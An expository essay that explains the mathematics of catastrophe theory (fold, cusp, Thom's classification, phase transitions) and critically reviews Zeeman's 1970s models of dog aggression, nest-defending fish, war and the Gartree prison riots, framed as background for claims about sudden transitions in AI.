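# Catastrophe theory's rise and fall in the 1970s as a precedent for talk of phase transitions in AI

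## How the cusp, the fold and the phase transition work

Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that classifies how a system can jump from one stable state to another while the conditions around it change smoothly. For example, a strip of card bows upward when its ends are pressed together. If a slowly growing force then pushes down on the bow, at some point the card snaps through and bows downward. The theory describes the geometry of that snap. In the 1970s its supporters applied it well beyond mechanics, to fighting dogs, prison riots, stock-market crashes, nerve impulses and growing embryos. In 1977 and 1978 critics attacked many of those applications as arbitrary and hard to refute. Researchers now use a similar vocabulary for artificial intelligence (AI), reporting abilities that emerge suddenly as models grow, phase transitions during training, and tipping points in behaviour.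 How far the older episode bears on these newer claims depends on what researchers are claiming when they use these words. Most of the mathematics behind the words needs only school calculus.

The French mathematician René Thom developed catastrophe theory in the 1960s. Christopher Zeeman, a British mathematician, named it and became its most energetic promoter. Thom's 1972 book, *Stabilité structurelle et morphogenèse*, and Zeeman's April 1976 article in *Scientific American* brought it to the public. Parts of the mathematics are older. According to *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003), Henri Poincaré founded the study of bifurcations in the 1880s, and Hassler Whitney had found the two simplest catastrophes, the fold and the cusp, by 1955. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's equilibria (its possible resting states)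 as some condition varies.

### Zeeman's rubber-band machine

Zeeman's 1976 article *Catastrophe Theory* describes a table-top toy he invented to show the idea. A cardboard disk turns on a pin that fixes its centre to a board. Two rubber bands are attached at the same point near the rim, and each is about as long, unstretched, as the disk is wide. A second pin fixes the far end of one band to the board. The experimenter holds the far end of the other band and moves it around on the opposite side of the disk from the second pin.

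The machine's one state variable, the quantity whose jump needs explaining, is the angle of the disk. Its two control parameters, the slowly changing conditions that shape the possible states, are the coordinates of the free end on the board. Its potential function is the elastic energy in the two bands, which depends on the disk's angle and the position of the free end. Friction damps any swinging, so the disk comes to rest at an angle where the energy is lower than at all nearby angles. The disk is like a ball that rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it is in, and moving the free end of the band changes the shape of the valleys.

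Moving the free end slowly usually turns the disk slowly, but in one region the disk sometimes swings suddenly to the other side. If the experimenter marks the free end's position on the board each time this happens, the marks trace a diamond with inward-curving sides and four sharp points, or cusps. The energy has a single valley when the free end is outside the diamond and two valleys, separated by a ridge, when it is inside.

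When the free end enters the diamond from the right, a second valley opens, but the ridge keeps the disk where it is. The disk stays there even after the new valley becomes lower than the old one. It swings over only when the free end leaves through the left side, where the ridge merges with the old valley and both disappear. On the way back, the disk stays put as the free end passes the left side and swings when it reaches the right side. Zeeman used "the dynamic" to mean the process that holds a system in its valley and carries it to another when that valley disappears. For the machine, the dynamic is elastic pull plus friction, which anyone can check. Applying the theory to a dog's mood or a share price requires finding a corresponding process.

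At the tips of the diamond, the landscape has an unusually flat floor. Tony Phillips worked out why in the American Mathematical Society's *The Catastrophe Machine* (2000). If the disk has radius 1 and the free end is placed so that the two bands pull equally in opposite directions, a small turn through an angle θ stretches one band by about 1 − cos θ and slackens the other by the same amount. The difference between the pulls is therefore proportional to 1 − cos θ, and only a fraction sin θ of it acts to turn the disk back. For small angles, (1 − cos θ) sin θ is close to θ³/2, so the energy is proportional to θ⁴, compared with θ² for an ordinary spring. Moving the free end sideways tilts the flat floor, and moving it straight away from the disk raises a hump in the middle.

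### Deriving the cusp

Those two deformations give the standard formula for the cusp catastrophe:

V = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

Here x is the state variable, and a and b are the control parameters. The term in a tilts the landscape, and the term in b raises the hump when b is positive. Zeeman called a the normal factor and b the splitting factor.

Equilibria are the places where the landscape is level, so that the slope dV/dx is zero:

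x³ − bx − a = 0

A cubic equation has either one or three real solutions, except in borderline cases where two coincide. One solution means there is a single valley, and three mean there are two valleys with a hilltop between them. The hilltop is also an equilibrium, but the slightest nudge moves the state off it.

The borderline cases are the interesting ones, because there a valley and a hilltop meet. At such a point the landscape is level and also has no curvature, so the second derivative vanishes as well: 3x² − b = 0, or x² = b/3. The equilibrium equation gives a = x³ − bx = x(x² − b), and putting b/3 in place of x² turns this into a = −2bx/3. Squaring both sides and substituting for x² once more gives a² = 4b³/27, or

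27a² = 4b³

The bifurcation set consists of the control values at which a stable state appears or disappears. Plotted with a and b as axes, it is a pair of curves that meet at the origin and spread apart as b grows. There are two stable states between the curves and one outside them.

When b = 3, the bifurcation set lies at a = 2 and a = −2. If a starts well below −2, the only state is negative. As a slowly increases, the state rises, reaching −1 when a reaches 2. There the cubic is x³ − 3x − 2, which factors into (x + 1)²(x − 2). The valley at −1 merges with the hilltop and disappears, so the state jumps to the remaining valley at x = 2. If a then decreases, the state stays on the upper branch past a = 0 and falls to 1 as a reaches −2. There the cubic factors into (x − 1)²(x + 2), and the state drops to −2.

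| a (with b = 3) | stable states | unstable state | state if a has been rising | state if a has been falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | none | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −1 | −1.88 and 1.53 | 0.35 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 and 1.73 | 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 and 1.88 | −0.35 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 2.10 | none | 2.10 | 2.10 |

Zeeman listed five signs of a cusp, and all of them can be read off these numbers. There are two stable states when a is between −2 and 2 (bimodality). At the edges of that range, a tiny change in a makes the state jump by three units (sudden jumps). The state jumps up at a = 2 and down at a = −2, so the jump point depends on the direction in which a is changing (hysteresis). On a slow path with b = 3, the state never comes to rest between −1 and 1 (an inaccessible middle).

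The fifth sign, divergence, appears when b changes rather than a. Suppose two trials start at b = −1, where there is one valley, with a = 0.01 in one and a = −0.01 in the other. Their states differ by about 0.02. If b then rises slowly to 3 in both trials, the states end near 1.73 and −1.73.

Zeeman advised that anyone who noticed one of the five signs should look for the other four, and that a process showing more than one was a candidate for a cusp model. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but the signs are weak evidence for a cusp because other things produce them too. For example, the weights of a herd of calves and cows are bimodal, with few animals in between, even though each calf gains weight gradually.

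The fold is the simpler catastrophe, with one control, a, and the formula V = x³/3 − ax. When a is positive, there is a valley at x = √a and a hilltop at x = −√a. As a falls to zero they meet and vanish, and for negative a there is no resting state. The formula doesn't show where the system goes next. A single fold has only one stable state, so bimodality and hysteresis need two folds facing each other, although Rosser attributes four of the five signs to the fold and only divergence to the cusp. The b = 3 slice of the cusp has two such folds, at a = 2 and a = −2.

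### Thom's theorem and its conditions

It is easy to write a formula that produces jumps, but the cusp has a special standing because of a classification theorem. Thom announced the theorem, and, as Rosser notes, Bernard Malgrange and John Mather proved it rigorously in the 1960s. It applies to systems that settle at a minimum of a potential function with at most four control parameters. Near any equilibrium where the potential loses its curvature, a typical family of such potentials has one of seven forms, which Zeeman's article gives as follows.

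| Catastrophe | Controls | State variables | Potential function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³/3 − ax |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴/4 − ax − bx²/2 |
| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵/5 − ax − bx²/2 − cx³/3 |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶/6 − ax − bx²/2 − cx³/3 − dx⁴/4 |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + y³ + ax + by + cxy |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² + ax + by + cx² + cy² |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x²y + y⁴ + ax + by + cx² + dy² |

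With two controls, only the fold and the cusp can occur, however many state variables the system has. One or two suitable combinations of those variables account for the jump, and the rest contribute squared terms whose curvature never vanishes. Zeeman relied on this when he modelled moods. The brain has billions of neurons, but if a potential governed them and two controls drove them, a single behaviour axis would be enough to draw the surface.

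The theorem applies only if a potential exists and the system settles quickly into its minima. Tim Poston and Alexander Woodcock explained in *Zeeman's Catastrophe Machine* (1973) that, in physical terms, friction must be strong enough that the system's motion on its way to rest can safely be ignored. The theorem does not apply to a system that settles into a repeating cycle, because such a system has no resting point. Zeeman conceded this in his article. The brain's alpha rhythm is such a cycle, and mathematicians did not then know the rules for jumps between cycles.

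The family must also be generic, meaning roughly that it contains no exact coincidence that a tiny change would destroy. Robbin (2013) states this precisely in the lecture slides *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market*: every potential can be approximated by a generic one, and every potential close enough to a generic one is also generic. If a is held at exactly 0 in the cusp formula and only b varies, the single valley splits symmetrically into two as b rises through 0, a pattern called a pitchfork. This one-control family is not generic. If a is 0.001 instead, one valley continues without interruption and the other appears separately, by a fold. The cusp with both controls keeps the same qualitative form under every such small change, up to a smooth relabelling. This property is called structural stability, a term Thom put in the title of his book.

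The limit of four controls is partly a convention. According to Rosser, a fifth raises the list to eleven forms, and beyond five there is no finite list. Zeeman defended four as enough for any process that depends only on position in space and on time.

The remaining conditions most restrict what a modeller can conclude. The result is local, and it holds only up to a smooth change of coordinates. *Thom catastrophes*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, states that a generic four-parameter family behaves like one of the seven "in the neighbourhood of a critical point", up to sign and change of variable. The machine illustrates both conditions. Its bifurcation set is a closed diamond, but the curves 27a² = 4b³ extend outward forever, so the formula describes only the region close to one tip. At the two side tips the energy is upside down, with a stable position between two unstable ones, whereas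 the standard cusp has an unstable position between two stable ones.

Zeeman's plain-language summary left out these qualifications. He wrote that whenever a continuously changing force has an abruptly changing effect, the process "must be described ...". Thom's theorem does not guarantee this for a process that nobody has shown to have a potential.

### What the theorem leaves to the modeller

A smooth change of coordinates preserves the number of stable states and the way they appear and disappear, but not sizes, distances or symmetry. In the worked example the state jumps from −1 to 2 on the way up and from 1 to −2 on the way down, three units each time. If we measure y = eˣ instead of x, the jump up runs from 0.37 to 7.39 and the jump down from 2.72 to 0.14, so the jump up is nearly three times as large. If we measure the control as eᵃ, the two thresholds move from 2 and −2 to 7.39 and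 0.14. Under the theorem these are all the same cusp.

The theorem therefore gives no units or scales. A modeller who wants to predict how large a crash will be, or how much provocation will make an animal attack, needs measurements or another theory. The theorem also doesn't identify the variables. The controls of aggression could be rage and fear, or hunger and distance from the nest, and the mathematics would be the same. It describes the shape of the surface only near the singular point, where the curves meet. Critics of the 1970s applications went further, arguing that most of them never really used the theorem.

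In the b = 3 example, the upper valley becomes the deeper one as soon as a passes 0, but the state does not jump to it until a = 2. This delay is an assumption about the dynamic, and it is easy to overlook. If random agitation is strong enough to carry the system over the ridge, the system will tend to be found in the deeper valley, and the jump will come near a = 0 in both directions, with no hysteresis. Zeeman called the rule of always taking the deeper valley Maxwell's convention and used it for ordinary boiling. The same potential gives different predictions under the two rules, and the classification does not determine which one applies.

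The theorem is useful when the potential comes from physics. Robbin says in his slides that he has no good formula for the energy in the machine's elastics, so he postulates a convenient one. The substitution is harmless if one can deform the true energy into the convenient one through intermediate potentials that are all generic, because the two are then equivalent and the cusp remains. The equivalence helps engineers, who rarely know their materials exactly. In the chapter *A Catastrophe Machine* (1984), Arnold, the Russian mathematician who extended Thom's classification, judged the use of the theory for elastic structures "irreproachably founded".

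### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Boiling and freezing are also sudden changes, and Zeeman listed the change from liquid to gas among his cusps. Physicists have a stricter account of phase transitions, which Kadanoff (2009) explains using a magnet in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*. The magnet is modelled as a lattice of atoms, each with a spin that points up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to line up, heat disrupts this alignment, and an outside magnetic field favours one direction. The average spin is the magnetisation.

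Magnetisation is the order parameter here, a measurable quantity that distinguishes one phase from another. Lev Landau introduced the general idea in 1937. According to *Influence of Generic Scale Invariance on Classical and Quantum Phase Transitions*, he defined the order parameter as a quantity that is zero in the disordered phase and nonzero in the ordered one. For a liquid and its vapour, it is the difference in their densities.

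There are two main kinds of phase transition, and a magnet shows both. Below a critical temperature, its spins line up even without an outside field. If the field then passes slowly through zero, the magnetisation jumps from one direction to the other. A discontinuous jump like this in the order parameter, here the magnetisation, is a first-order transition. When the magnet cools from above the critical temperature with no field, the magnetisation stays at zero until the critical temperature and then grows steadily. This is a continuous transition, and the place where it occurs is a critical point.

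In a simplified theory that Pierre Weiss devised early in the twentieth century, each spin feels only the average of its neighbours. It gives an equation for the magnetisation m in a field h at temperature T, with critical temperature T_c:

m = tanh(h + (T_c/T)m)

Expanding this for small m and keeping terms up to the cube gives m³ − 3(T_c/T − 1)m − 3h = 0, which is the cusp equation with a = 3h and b = 3(T_c/T − 1). The field is the normal factor and cooling is the splitting factor. Zeeman's claim that phase transitions and cusps are related is therefore correct, though limited.

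Physicists define a phase transition as a point where the free energy is singular, meaning that its curve has a break or a kink. (Free energy is the quantity that a system at fixed temperature minimises, and it takes disorder into account as well as energy.) To calculate it, physicists add up an exponential term for every possible arrangement of the spins and take the logarithm. A finite lattice has a finite number of arrangements, and a finite sum of exponentials is smooth and always positive, so its logarithm is smooth too, with no break or kink. Kadanoff therefore concludes that phase transitions cannot occur in any finite system.

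Real magnets are finite, yet they seem to flip. Kadanoff explains that the change gets steeper as the system grows. A single spin in a field h has average value tanh h, which goes from −0.96 to 0.96 as h goes from −2 to 2. If a hundred spins locked together and turned as a block, the formula would be tanh(100h), and the same change would happen between h = −0.02 and h = 0.02. For a million spins, the range would shrink to two millionths on either side of zero. With as many spins as there are atoms in a lump of iron, no instrument could tell the curve from a jump, but it becomes a true jump only in the limit of infinite size.

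Physicists disagreed about this for a long time. At a 1937 meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals, whose equation describes both the liquid and the gas, the audience could not agree whether the standard sum could explain a sharp transition, so the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

Weiss's equation splits into two branches at the critical temperature even for a handful of spins, although a true phase transition requires an infinite system. Kadanoff calls this a "grave failure" of the theory. The equation also predicts that a one-dimensional chain of spins will become ordered, which never happens above absolute zero. Its critical exponents, the powers that govern behaviour near the critical point, are wrong for many real materials. A cusp equation can therefore be qualitatively right about phase transitions and still predict one where none exists.

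The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield argues in *Less is Different* (2011) that using the infinite limit is still justified, because it is often easier to calculate than the value for a huge finite system and the error is negligible. Engineers treat a steel rod as a continuous substance for the same reason. This defence holds only if the system is big enough for the error to be small, which has to be checked case by case.

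### Steep curves, thresholds, bifurcations and phase transitions

People often use one word for four different things, the mildest of which is a steep curve. For example, the function 1/(1 + e^(−10c)), where c is a control variable, climbs from under 1% to over 99% as c goes from −0.5 to 0.5. Someone who measures it only at c = −1 and c = 1 will find a value near 0% and then one near 100%, but measurements at closer intervals would show the values in between. The function is smooth throughout, has one value for each c, and follows the same path when c decreases as when it increases.

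A threshold is a value of a control, or of the state itself, at which some outcome switches. It may be in the system, like the current that blows a fuse, or in the rule used to score it. If an exam's pass mark is 50, a rise from 49 to 51 turns a fail into a pass, though the candidate has learned only slightly more. Looking at the underlying quantity before the rule is applied shows which kind of threshold it is.

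A bifurcation changes the set of available states, but it doesn't always produce a jump. In the pitchfork, with a held at 0, the state moves away from zero gradually as b rises, as √b or −√b. A fold does produce a jump, and it also gives two stable states at the same control value, which a merely steep curve cannot. To tell the two apart, one can slowly raise the control, then slowly lower it, and see whether the jump happens at a different value. Noise complicates this test, because a finite magnet, given long enough, wanders through all its arrangements, and the difference between the upward and downward paths shrinks the longer one waits at each step.

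A phase transition occurs in a system of many interacting parts. Showing one requires an order parameter and evidence from systems of different sizes, because the change sharpens as the system grows. One curve from one system cannot show this, however steep it is. Phase transitions, bifurcations and steep curves can overlap. A large magnet has a phase transition, which a bifurcation in Weiss's equation approximates, and its magnetisation follows a steep curve when measured in a laboratory.

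The terms "critical" and "tipping point" also cause confusion. In physics, a critical point marks a continuous transition, but in the literature on tipping, a critical transition is an abrupt jump, as *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review across disciplines, notes. The review also distinguishes three causes of tipping: a slowly moving control can cross a bifurcation, random fluctuations can push the system out of its valley, or a control can change too quickly for the system to keep up with a resting state that still exists.

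*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes the bifurcation as the original meaning of "tipping point" and one of many mechanisms the term now covers. The cusp with b = 3 and a = 1 shows how a jump can happen without a bifurcation. The state sits at −1.53 and the hilltop at −0.35, so a random kick of 1.2 is enough to push the state over the hilltop, after which it settles in the upper valley at 1.88. The jump is as abrupt as any in Zeeman's article, but no equilibrium has appeared, vanished or changed its stability.

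## Models of dog aggression and prison riots

### The angry, frightened dog

The first example in Zeeman's *Scientific American* article is a dog that is both angry and afraid. He took the psychology from the animal behaviour researcher Konrad Lorenz, who held that rage and fear have opposite effects on a dog's aggression and that both show in its face. An angry dog opens its mouth or bares its teeth, and a frightened one flattens its ears.

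Rage and fear are the model's control parameters. The state variable is the dog's behaviour, which ranges from retreat through cowering, avoidance, neutrality, growling and snarling to attack. For each mixture of rage and fear, Zeeman asked which behaviour was most likely. A dog that is only angry will probably attack, a dog that is only afraid will probably run, and a dog that is neither will do nothing in particular. He argued that a dog that is both very angry and very afraid will either attack or flee, and that indifference is its least likely response.

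If we plot the most likely behaviour as a height above each mixture of the two moods, we get a pleated surface. Where one mood dominates, the surface has a single sheet. Where both are strong, it has an upper sheet for aggression and a lower sheet for submission, joined by a middle sheet for the least likely behaviour.

Zeeman gave no equation linking the moods to the surface, but the standard cusp formula can stand in for one. Let the normal factor be a = 3(rage − fear) and the splitting factor be b = rage + fear − 2, in arbitrary units, and keep rage at 2. With no fear, the state is 1.82, well on the aggressive side. Fear of 2 lowers it only to 1.41, and fear of 2.5 to 1.00. At about 2.51 the upper sheet ends and the state drops to −1.83, so the dog breaks off its attack and runs. Zeeman called this a flight catastrophe. If the fear then subsides, the dog stays submissive below 2.51 until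 fear has fallen to about 1.71, when it suddenly attacks. A frightened dog that somebody steadily provokes also attacks suddenly, which is Zeeman's own example of an attack catastrophe. If rage and fear rise together from zero, the dog ends up on either the aggressive or the submissive sheet, depending on a slight difference between the two moods as it passes the tip of the cusp.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 3 in the formula. If we replace it with 1 and take the formula literally, the upper sheet never ends on this path, and the dog keeps attacking however frightened it gets. Both versions are the same cusp under Thom's theorem, so we would need measurements of dogs to choose between them.

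Zeeman makes the main step of his argument in a single sentence, writing that because behaviour is bimodal at some control points, catastrophe theory lets us deduce "the shape of the entire surface". A graph of likelihood against behaviour has one peak where one mood dominates, and two peaks with a dip between them where both moods are strong. If the graph changes smoothly as the moods change, its peaks and dips together form a smooth surface, and with two controls a typical surface of this kind can have only folds and cusps. The surface has one sheet at the back and three at the front, so somewhere it must have a pleat that closes at a point.

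That reasoning, which critics later attacked as typical of the method, depends on several assumptions about dogs. The likelihood has to be a smooth function of the two moods alone, and the dog has to stay on its current peak until that peak vanishes. Each dog's behavior also has to be bimodal. A bimodal record doesn't establish this, since a mixture of bold and timid dogs would produce one too, just as a mixed herd of calves and cows has bimodal weights.

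Zeeman also described the dog in two ways that don't quite agree. He first said that a dog in the two-sheeted region may attack or flee, with a high probability of each. He later restored determinism by adding the dog's recent history, so that an enraged dog made fearful behaves differently from a fearful dog made angry. Under the first description, an attacking dog will sometimes flee well before it reaches the edge of the sheet, while under the second it will flee only at the edge.

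Zeeman reported no trials with dogs that could have separated these readings. Lorenz's facial signs would have made trials awkward anyway, because bared teeth are the measure of rage but are also part of snarling, which is a point on the behaviour scale. An experimenter would need a separate way to control rage, such as varying the strength of a provocation. They could then test for hysteresis by holding the provocation constant and comparing the level of threat at which the dog retreats with the level at which it attacks again. If the two levels coincide in slow trials with individual dogs, there is no hysteresis and the model is wrong. Dogs that often stand still when rage and fear are both strong would also count against it, though the model doesn't specify how often is too often.

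Zeeman called his examples, including the dog, "a phenomenological model only", one that reproduces the form of the behaviour without a mechanism behind it. As a possible mechanism, he proposed that moods are attractors of large networks of neurons, probably in the limbic system. An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, to which a system returns after a disturbance. The rubber-band machine's resting angle is an example. Zeeman thought his proposal was less suited to the cerebral cortex, where activity is more complex.

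Zeeman's evidence was that moods are stable, and that a stable state implies an attractor, which is nearly true by definition. This doesn't show that the attractors are single resting points, the only kind Thom's theorem covers, or that only two quantities control them.

Ian Stewart (1983), a Warwick mathematician, defended the dog model in *Catastrophe Theory: State of the Art and Potential Applications*, a report funded by the US Office of Naval Research. Some readers had complained that aggression is too complicated to measure on one axis. Stewart replied that the theorem justifies the single axis, as Zeeman had assumed for moods, and that almost any random combination of the variables would show the jump. He admitted that the practical value of this reduction was unclear. He thought the real difficulty was the number of control variables. A physicist can purify copper and hold its temperature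 constant to find Ohm's law, but "no one has yet been able to purify a dog". Hunger, training and the smell of another dog may all affect the animal at once, and the theorem doesn't help remove them.

### Fish that defend a nest

Zeeman used the same surface to model tropical fish that keep permanent nests on coral reefs. The controls are the size of an intruder and the distance from the nest. A diver can measure both with a ruler, without having to infer the fish's mood.

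A fish that meets a larger one far from its nest flees towards the nest until it reaches what Zeeman called the defence perimeter, where it turns and fights. A fish that starts in its nest chases the intruder outwards and gives up at the attack perimeter. The defence perimeter is smaller than the attack perimeter because the fish switches behaviour late in both directions. Zeeman added that a larger intruder can come closer to the nest before the fish fights.

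He also saw support for the model in mating pairs, where the partner nearer the nest defends it more vigorously. This is weak support, because any model in which a fish grows bolder near home gives the same result, with or without a fold.

The order of the two perimeters is a better test, since a fish with one fixed boundary would turn at the same distance each way. But such a fish would also pass the test if it were slow to react. Suppose the boundary is 2 metres from the nest, the fish swims at 30 centimetres a second, and it needs one second to react. It turns at 1.7 metres on the way in and 2.3 metres on the way out. A researcher can tell this delay from true hysteresis by repeating the trial at lower speeds. The gap between the two distances shrinks towards zero if the cause is reaction time, and levels off at some fixed width if there are two stable states.

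With a cusp, the gap should also depend on the intruder's size and vanish below a certain size, which neither reaction time nor a pair of folds at fixed distances would produce. If nearness to the nest replaces rage and size replaces fear in the formula used for the dog, an intruder of size 1 gives no gap. For size 1.5, the chasing fish gives up when nearness falls to 1.39 and the fleeing fish turns when it rises to 1.66. For size 2, the figures are 1.71 and 2.51. The units are again arbitrary, but measurements could contradict the pattern of a gap that appears above a certain size and then widens.

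Colgan, Nowell and Stokes tested the fish model experimentally in 1980. Stewart chose their work as one of three case histories that had gone through both experiment and evaluation, which he called unusual in the field. He wrote that fitting the data in each case had produced new ideas and topics that nobody could have anticipated without the original model. He was claiming that the model was fruitful, which is weaker than claiming that the perimeters came out in the predicted order or that the gap closed for small intruders.

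Later fieldwork suggests a third control, the stage the nest has reached. For *Dynamics of nest defense by male centrarchid fish*, snorkellers watched nests of fish in the sunfish and bass family in Lake Opinicon, Ontario, in 1981 and 1982. They followed males from the egg stage until the males left the nest, and found that defence was related to the nest's stage. A father's perimeters may therefore shift from week to week even if the intruder's size stays the same. An experimenter could allow for this by comparing only nests of the same age. The two-control surface would then be a slice through a larger one, and a study that pooled all the nests could blur the edges or show a gap where there was none.

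Zeeman's lecture *Introduction to Catastrophe Theory and its Application to Physics and Sociology*, given at Gresham College in London in April 1989, still covered the fight-or-flight response and animal nests.

### Arguments, self-pity, fasting and war

Zeeman applied the dog's surface to human quarrels, keeping anger and fear as the controls and making the intensity of the conflict the state. Anger and fear are harder to measure in people than in dogs. In his model, people discuss the matter rationally when both emotions are low. As the emotions rise, the choice narrows to stronger assertions or concessions, then to invective or apology, and finally to fury or tears. He therefore advised people to state their case and leave so that the other person can calm down. This may be good advice, but many people have reached it without the model. He provided no data from actual arguments and no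 method for scoring them.

In the model of self-pity, anxiety and frustration are the controls and mood is the state. Anxiety pushes a person onto the lower sheet, where sympathy seems to have no effect. A sarcastic remark adds frustration, which moves the person across the cusp and turns the self-pity into anger, after which the tension eases. Zeeman thought this explained why sarcasm works where sympathy fails. But lowering anxiety would also move a person off the lower sheet, and one would expect sympathy to do that. Zeeman had to assume that sarcasm raises frustration far enough and that sympathy doesn't lower anxiety far enough. The difference between the two remarks comes from that assumption, and the geometry would fit the opposite finding just as well.

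To model anorexia nervosa, Zeeman needed more than the cusp's two controls. He and J. Hevesi, a British psychotherapist, used the butterfly catastrophe, which has four controls and can have a third stable state between the other two. Hunger was the normal factor, and abnormal attitudes to food were the splitting factor. Loss of self-control, measured by loss of weight, skewed the cusp. As self-control weakens, the patient passes from constant fasting into a cycle of fasting and gorging. The fourth control was the reassurance that Hevesi gave patients while they were in a trance, which created the middle state, through which they could return to normal eating.

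The anorexia model is the only human model in the article that Zeeman linked to an outcome. He wrote that, in a survey of 1,000 anorexic patients, Hevesi's were the only ones to say they had been completely cured. Even taken at face value, the survey concerns the therapy, which could succeed or fail whether or not the model's surface was right. Testing the model would have required records of weight, hunger and eating, to show whether gorging began where the bent cusp predicted.

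Zeeman's model of war returned to two controls, with threat replacing rage and cost replacing fear. The model's output is a nation's policy, which ranges from full-scale attack through blockade and neutrality to appeasement and surrender. When threat and cost are both high, public opinion splits into hawks and doves. Here Zeeman did specify a dynamic, in which the government seeks support by adjusting its policy towards whatever nearby option wins more approval. Policy therefore stays on one sheet of the surface until that sheet ends, then jumps. A threatened nation makes concession after concession and then suddenly declares war, while a nation at war escalates as costs rise and then suddenly surrenders.

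The dynamic is easier to question for governments than for dogs, because people know something about governments. A cabinet that reads opinion polls can see that a very different policy has more support and switch to it early. It would then follow Maxwell's convention, and the delays before war and surrender, which Zeeman said he recognised as hysteresis, would largely disappear. To check this, a historian would need a measure of threat and cost that doesn't rely on knowing when the war began.

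A nation that negotiates steadily when threat and cost are both high is also a counterexample to the cusp model, which makes the middle ground inaccessible under those conditions. But the butterfly catastrophe adds a middle sheet, which Zeeman used to represent a body of opinion in favour of negotiation. He had good mathematical reasons to use the butterfly for behaviour with three modes. Unless somebody measures its two extra controls, though, a modeller can explain hawks and doves with the cusp and switch to the butterfly to explain compromise, so neither outcome counts against the theory.

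Isnard and Zeeman set out the war model in a chapter for social scientists, presenting their "modest examples" as a suggestion of what the method might do. Sussmann and Zahler (1978) chose this model as their example in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*. They judged that its catastrophes only restate the fact that discontinuities exist, and that its hypotheses are either ambiguous or far-fetched. The first complaint seems right about the sudden declaration of war, which the modellers took as their starting point. It is less fair to the delays, which could in principle be tested, since the model would be wrong if wars began and ended at the same levels of threat and cost. Stewart, who was on the other side of the dispute, still called most models in the social sciences "qualitative and speculative".

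### Gartree Prison in 1972

The prison study went a step further by using the 1972 records of Gartree, a high-security prison in Leicestershire, as data. Zeeman wrote it with C. Hall, P. J. Harrison, H. Marriage and P. Shapland. It first appeared as *A model for prison disturbances* (1975), a twenty-page report from the Directorate of Psychological Services in London. Zeeman also gave a short account, *Prison disturbances* (1976), in the proceedings of an April 1975 conference in Seattle, and all five published the journal version, *A Model for Institutional Disturbances*, in 1976.

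The state variable is the level of disorder, from quiet to riot. Tension is the normal factor, so disorder tends to rise with it. Alienation is the splitting factor. When alienation is low, disorder grows gradually with tension. When it is high, the prisoners stay quiet for longer, then riot suddenly, and calm doesn't return until tension has fallen well below the level that set off the riot.

The two controls, tension and alienation, can't be measured directly, so the researchers used substitutes. They measured tension by sickness, applications to see the governor and welfare visits, and alienation by punishment and segregation. They plotted the year's figures for tension against those for alienation and laid a cusp over the points. For the cusp to fit, the outbreaks should lie where the prison's path leaves the region with two stable states, at the edge where the quiet state disappears.

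The problem is that the modeller has so many choices. Even in the simplest placement, where the cusp opens in the direction of rising alienation, the modeller must choose three numbers: the tension and the alienation at the tip, and the rate at which the two edges spread. Combining three kinds of record into one index of tension requires two relative weights, and combining two kinds into an index of alienation requires another. That makes six choices before tilting or bending the cusp, which Thom's theorem also permits.

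One prison has few riots in a year, which is little data for testing a model that involves six choices. Philip Wheatley (1981), an English prison official writing in the *Prison Service Journal*, listed the most important disorders since the Parkhurst riot of 1969 and named outbreaks at only three prisons, Gartree, Hull and Wormwood Scrubs. There was also no standard way to estimate a cusp from data. F. Craig Johnson and R. C. Lacher, who edited the Navy-funded report of 1983, wrote that "practically nothing" had been done on the statistics of elementary catastrophes.

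A fair test would also have compared the cusp with a simpler model, most obviously one in which prisoners riot whenever tension passes a fixed threshold. That model requires one number instead of the cusp's three. To prefer the cusp, one would want evidence that the threshold changes with alienation and that order returns at a lower tension than the one at which it broke down.

Jonathan Rosenhead, an operational researcher, attacked the prison riot study in *New Scientist* in 1976. He and other critics objected to its choice of variables and its statistics, and worried about what prison authorities might do with the model.

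Later work on prisons gives the objection about variables considerable support. *Predicting Major Prison Incidents*, a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, reviewed several attempts to forecast riots from routine records. Officers have wide latitude over what they report, and when unrest is growing and staff morale is falling, recorded offences may drop because officers avoid confrontations. An index of alienation based on punishments could then fall as a riot approached. Reporting habits can also push figures up. Prisons in the state of Victoria logged 1,711 incidents in 1988 and 2,179 in the first nine months of 1989, a rise the study attributed mainly to officers getting used to a new computer system.

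Applications to the governor have a similar weakness. *Predicting Major Prison Incidents* describes David Aziz's comparison of two maximum-security prisons in New York State. Officials considered Green Haven the most crisis-prone prison in the state and Attica the least. The number of grievances prisoners filed, a measure that resembles Gartree's count of applications, was about the same at both prisons, but Green Haven took twice as long to process them and had a longer backlog.

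Punishment and segregation are also flawed as controls because riots cause them. After a disturbance, a governor punishes and isolates those involved, so the index of alienation jumps as a result of the disorder it is supposed to help explain. In a cusp model, the controls should change slowly while the state responds quickly. If they jump together, the path on the control plane no longer shows which came first. A modeller could address this by using only figures recorded before each outbreak.

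The incident counts are also small. In *Predicting Major Prison Incidents*, even prisons with about 500 inmates had only around ten incidents a month of the kinds earlier researchers had used as warning signs. If such incidents happened at random at a steady rate of ten a month, about one month in twelve would have fifteen or more by chance. The study's statistical tests showed that changes in these counts could not have predicted either of the two major incidents in Victoria in 1988 and 1989.

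Richard Wilsnack surveyed prison administrators in 48 American states and found some conditions that were necessary for collective violence, but none that made it certain. This appears to conflict with Zeeman's rule that a catastrophe is "inevitable" once the control point has passed all the way through the cusp. Both could hold if a rumour or an alleged beating can set off a riot in an alienated prison before it reaches the far edge of the cusp. The model would then need a term for chance events, and it would give a probability of riot instead of a fixed threshold.

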